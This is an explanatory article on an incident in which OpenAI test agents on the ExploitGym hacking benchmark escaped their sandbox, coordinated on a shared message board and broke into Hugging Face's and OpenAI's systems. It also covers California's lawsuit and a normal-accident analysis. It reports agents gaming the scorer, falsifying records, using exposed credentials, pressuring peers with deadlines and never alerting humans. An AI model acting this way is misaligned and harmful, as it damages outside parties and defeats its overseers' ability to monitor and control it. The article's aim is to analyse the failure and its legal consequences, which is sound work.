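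The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a secret string of text, called the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The test's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks, nobody could retrieve the flag by using the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

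- 8 July: An agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found it, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had sent over 1,000 messages.
- 9 July: By now the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and expected the scorer to reject a flag that an agent had not obtained in the intended way. They started large joint projects to fool the scorer.
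- 10 July: An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them.
- 11 July: The same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others joined in, and by the afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack.
- 12 July: Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why.
- 13 July: Hugging Face locked out the rest.

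About 1,200 agents used the message board during these days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a group of computers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the activity to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

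The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. Hugging Face concluded instead that the intruders wanted the answers to the test. These motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer treated it.

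The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted the flags they had already worked out. OpenAI could not have predicted their behaviour without also predicting this mistake.

At least one agent declined to take part after reasoning that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would manipulate a real person. But such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main phase joined the attack, though many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. In the British test, too, recognising that an attack was wrong did not reliably stop Claude Mythos 5 from carrying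 it out.

### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They agreed to study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI had chosen. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of the company's safeguards. They had no access to the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents, so they could not test how it would behave in other situations.

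OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which the investigators estimated covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The records were far too long for them to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. This public model had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained steps that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer, though the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious.

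OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, but they state that, apart from the removals they mark, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. The report's order of events is more reliable than its percentages for motives, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that sent them but had little time to check the model's classifications.

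### Warning signs before July

The account of events before the period they studied relies on OpenAI's statements. The company had little reason to invent facts that count against it, but it chose which facts to publish.

| Date | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes asking one another for a missing file. One uses an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. |
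| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and some use exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. At about this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the shared software service. An alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it can continue. |
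| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down. Staff discover the takeover, block the route the agents used and rebuild the service. The tests resume. |

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the company's systems both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training then reinforced the probing. OpenAI found these trends when it reviewed its records after the attack. They were discoverable in June, but nobody had yet pieced them together.

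Cheating on tests has a much longer history. OpenAI's post describes a program from about a decade ago that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting targets instead of finishing the race.

OpenAI could also have predicted which tasks would cause trouble. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, and before the attack, 198 of them (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Removing them all would have weakened the test, since some might just be difficult and a stronger model's success on them would be informative. But OpenAI could have given agents an acceptable way to report that a task seemed impossible.

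The scale and organisation of the attack were much harder to foresee. In May an agent asked strangers for a file, but in July hundreds of agents divided up the work, followed coordinators and built file-sharing systems. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. The target was only partly new. Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials, but in July they broke into the company's servers.

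OpenAI's spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" in July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That is a fair description of 700 agents attacking one company together, but it fits the cheating, the escapes and the contact between agents much less well, because OpenAI's agents had already done all three by the end of May.

### Why many agents are harder to predict than one

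The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features:

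- Complex interaction. Parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see.
- Tight coupling. One event leads to the next so quickly or directly that people have little chance to step in.

A university has complex interactions but loose coupling. If a lecturer falls ill, someone can reschedule the class, and double-booking a room harms nobody. In a reactor, a small fault can set off others within minutes.

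A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, or 45 pairs for ten agents and 719,400 for 1,200. Most pairs on the message board probably never exchanged messages, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones would. A tester who studied one agent at a time would have seen none of these exchanges.

Sharing also increases the effect of a rare discovery. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a working password. If 1,200 agents work separately, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find a password, but on average only about one will have it. If they share what they find, one discovery gives all 1,200 the password. A developer who correctly measures each agent's success rate could therefore still badly underestimate what the group can do.

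Agents can also influence one another's choices. In a 1978 paper on riots and other collective behaviour, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this makes a group hard to predict. Suppose 100 agents will each join an attack only after a certain number of others have joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on. All 100 will join, one after another. But if the second agent needs two others instead of one, the first agent joins and the rest stay out. The two groups are almost identical, so even an accurate measure of their average willingness to attack would not reveal which one was dangerous.

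OpenAI's agents responded to one another. One reasoned that attacking outside systems went beyond its task but that it should continue, partly because of "peers doing it". When another paused over running unauthorised code, it received a message on the board to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. On 11 July the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, after news that one agent had found a method that worked. That news gave each of the others its own reason to join, so imitation may not be the main cause of the rise.

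The July attack fits the first half of Perrow's theory well. A service for installing software became a message board, and this combined with impossible tasks, agents that ran for days, missing safeguards and credentials that strangers had left on the internet. OpenAI could probably have tolerated each of the last four conditions separately.

The coupling was tight only in places. The attack unfolded within hours, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. But the break-in came more than six weeks after the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation, and over two days after the new message board appeared. Anyone at OpenAI who had been reading the board could have ended the test.

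Perrow distinguished accidents in which nobody understood the interactions that caused them from accidents in which managers disregarded a known danger. The July attack has elements of both. His theory helps explain why nobody predicted the form the attack would take, but not why the June test kept running after an alert.

Other researchers have countered Perrow's pessimism with the example of aircraft carriers, whose crews run complex, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents. Even a junior crew member can halt a landing. OpenAI could give its staff a similar power by making a pause automatic after an alert. It could also reduce the interactions by giving each agent its own software service. Neither measure requires predicting what the agents will try. The company says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and expanding its monitoring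 of agents' reasoning.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two kinds of claim against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. This claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading, not on whether anyone could have predicted the attack.

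The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. The state wants a court to end a continuing danger, so the chance of another escape matters as much as the harm already done.

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations, and he is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the maximum penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted each customer the company had misled as a violation. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its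 models could cost the company more than either penalty.

California claims OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack among the more than 80.

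These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents among millions of runs would be a low rate, though not a reassuring one if a single incident can involve 700 agents and last more than two days.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety and describes similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information.

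### OpenAI's reply and the facts still in dispute

OpenAI responded to the suit in a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company points to its technical report, the outside investigation it commissioned and the safeguards it has since strengthened. It objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified.

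Other developers have reported similar incidents, so Bonta may have to explain why he sued only one. But a shared problem is a weak legal excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the forecast of a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tugs had working radios at the time, but Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's argument could also help the state, since a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. However, much of the evidence from other laboratories emerged after the July attack, so it cannot show what OpenAI should have known in June.

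OpenAI's actions between 5 and 7 July give it a better answer. It took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told the service's maker about the flaw. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. But the company concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

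OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack, and its own report describes most of the warning signs. Much of the rest is still allegation. The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them. These unproven claims include the misleading assurances, the culture of haste, the attacks on other targets and the number of loss-of-control incidents, though the state attributes that number to OpenAI.

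California and OpenAI also give different accounts of how the company discovered the attack. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI writes that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company has cooperated. The attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that it received little beyond public material and heavily edited messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

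Most recently, Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. OpenAI faces a separate suit over the attack in a California state court. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit brought it and alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control.

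### Unpredictable models and a foreseeable attack

The state asserts in its complaint that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true, because the first claim is about the agents' particular actions and the second is about the kind of harm. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted which agents would join, which server they would enter or that they would misunderstand the scorer. But after June, the company could have predicted that agents given difficult hacking tasks would look for another way out of the test. California's courts tend to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a court could accept both claims.

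The models' unpredictability also helps the state's case, because it gave OpenAI a reason to take more care. The company could not rely on its agents to stay within their tasks, so it needed barriers and monitoring that would work whatever the agents tried.

But this reasoning goes too far if it treats every harm as foreseeable whenever a developer knows its model is unpredictable, because every leading developer knows this. Suppose one company gives each agent a separate environment, has staff watching day and night, and stops a test at the first sign of trouble. An agent still escapes through an unknown flaw and damages a stranger's computer within a minute. A second company restarts its tests after two escapes without finding out how the agents were communicating, and its agents do the same damage. By this standard, both harms were equally foreseeable, because both companies knew their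 models were unpredictable.

In a negligence case, a court could still tell the careful company from the careless one by asking whether each had taken reasonable precautions. To judge that, it would need some idea of how likely an escape was. Calling the models unpredictable doesn't give a probability, but earlier incidents can. Suppose a company first puts the chance that a test will harm an outsider at one in 1,000, with a likely loss of $5 million. By Hand's formula the expected loss is $5,000, so the company may reasonably do without a $40,000 precaution. Then agents reach the internet in two of its next ten tests. Even if only one escape in ten harms anyone, the chance of harm is now about 2% per test and the expected loss is $100,000. Leaving out the $40,000 precaution would now be careless, even though the models are no less predictable than before.

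The state's case is therefore stronger when it relies on the warnings rather than on unpredictability in general. By OpenAI's own account, one team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and other staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents on 27 June. OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. This helps explain the failure but is a weaker excuse for it, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as something the company knows. Repairing one route also offered limited reassurance, because agents had already found more than one way around the controls.

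A suitable precaution also seems to have existed. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company had good reason to switch off filters that stop a model from hacking, because it wanted to measure how well the model could hack. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered any agent's score.

If the same attack had happened in early May, before any agent had left a note for another, the state would have had much less evidence. It could have cited the long history of cheating and OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, but not an earlier escape by these agents. OpenAI could then have argued with some force that a careful developer would have run the test the same way. That argument was much harder to make by 7 July, when the company restarted the tests two days after finding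 that agents had taken over part of its system.
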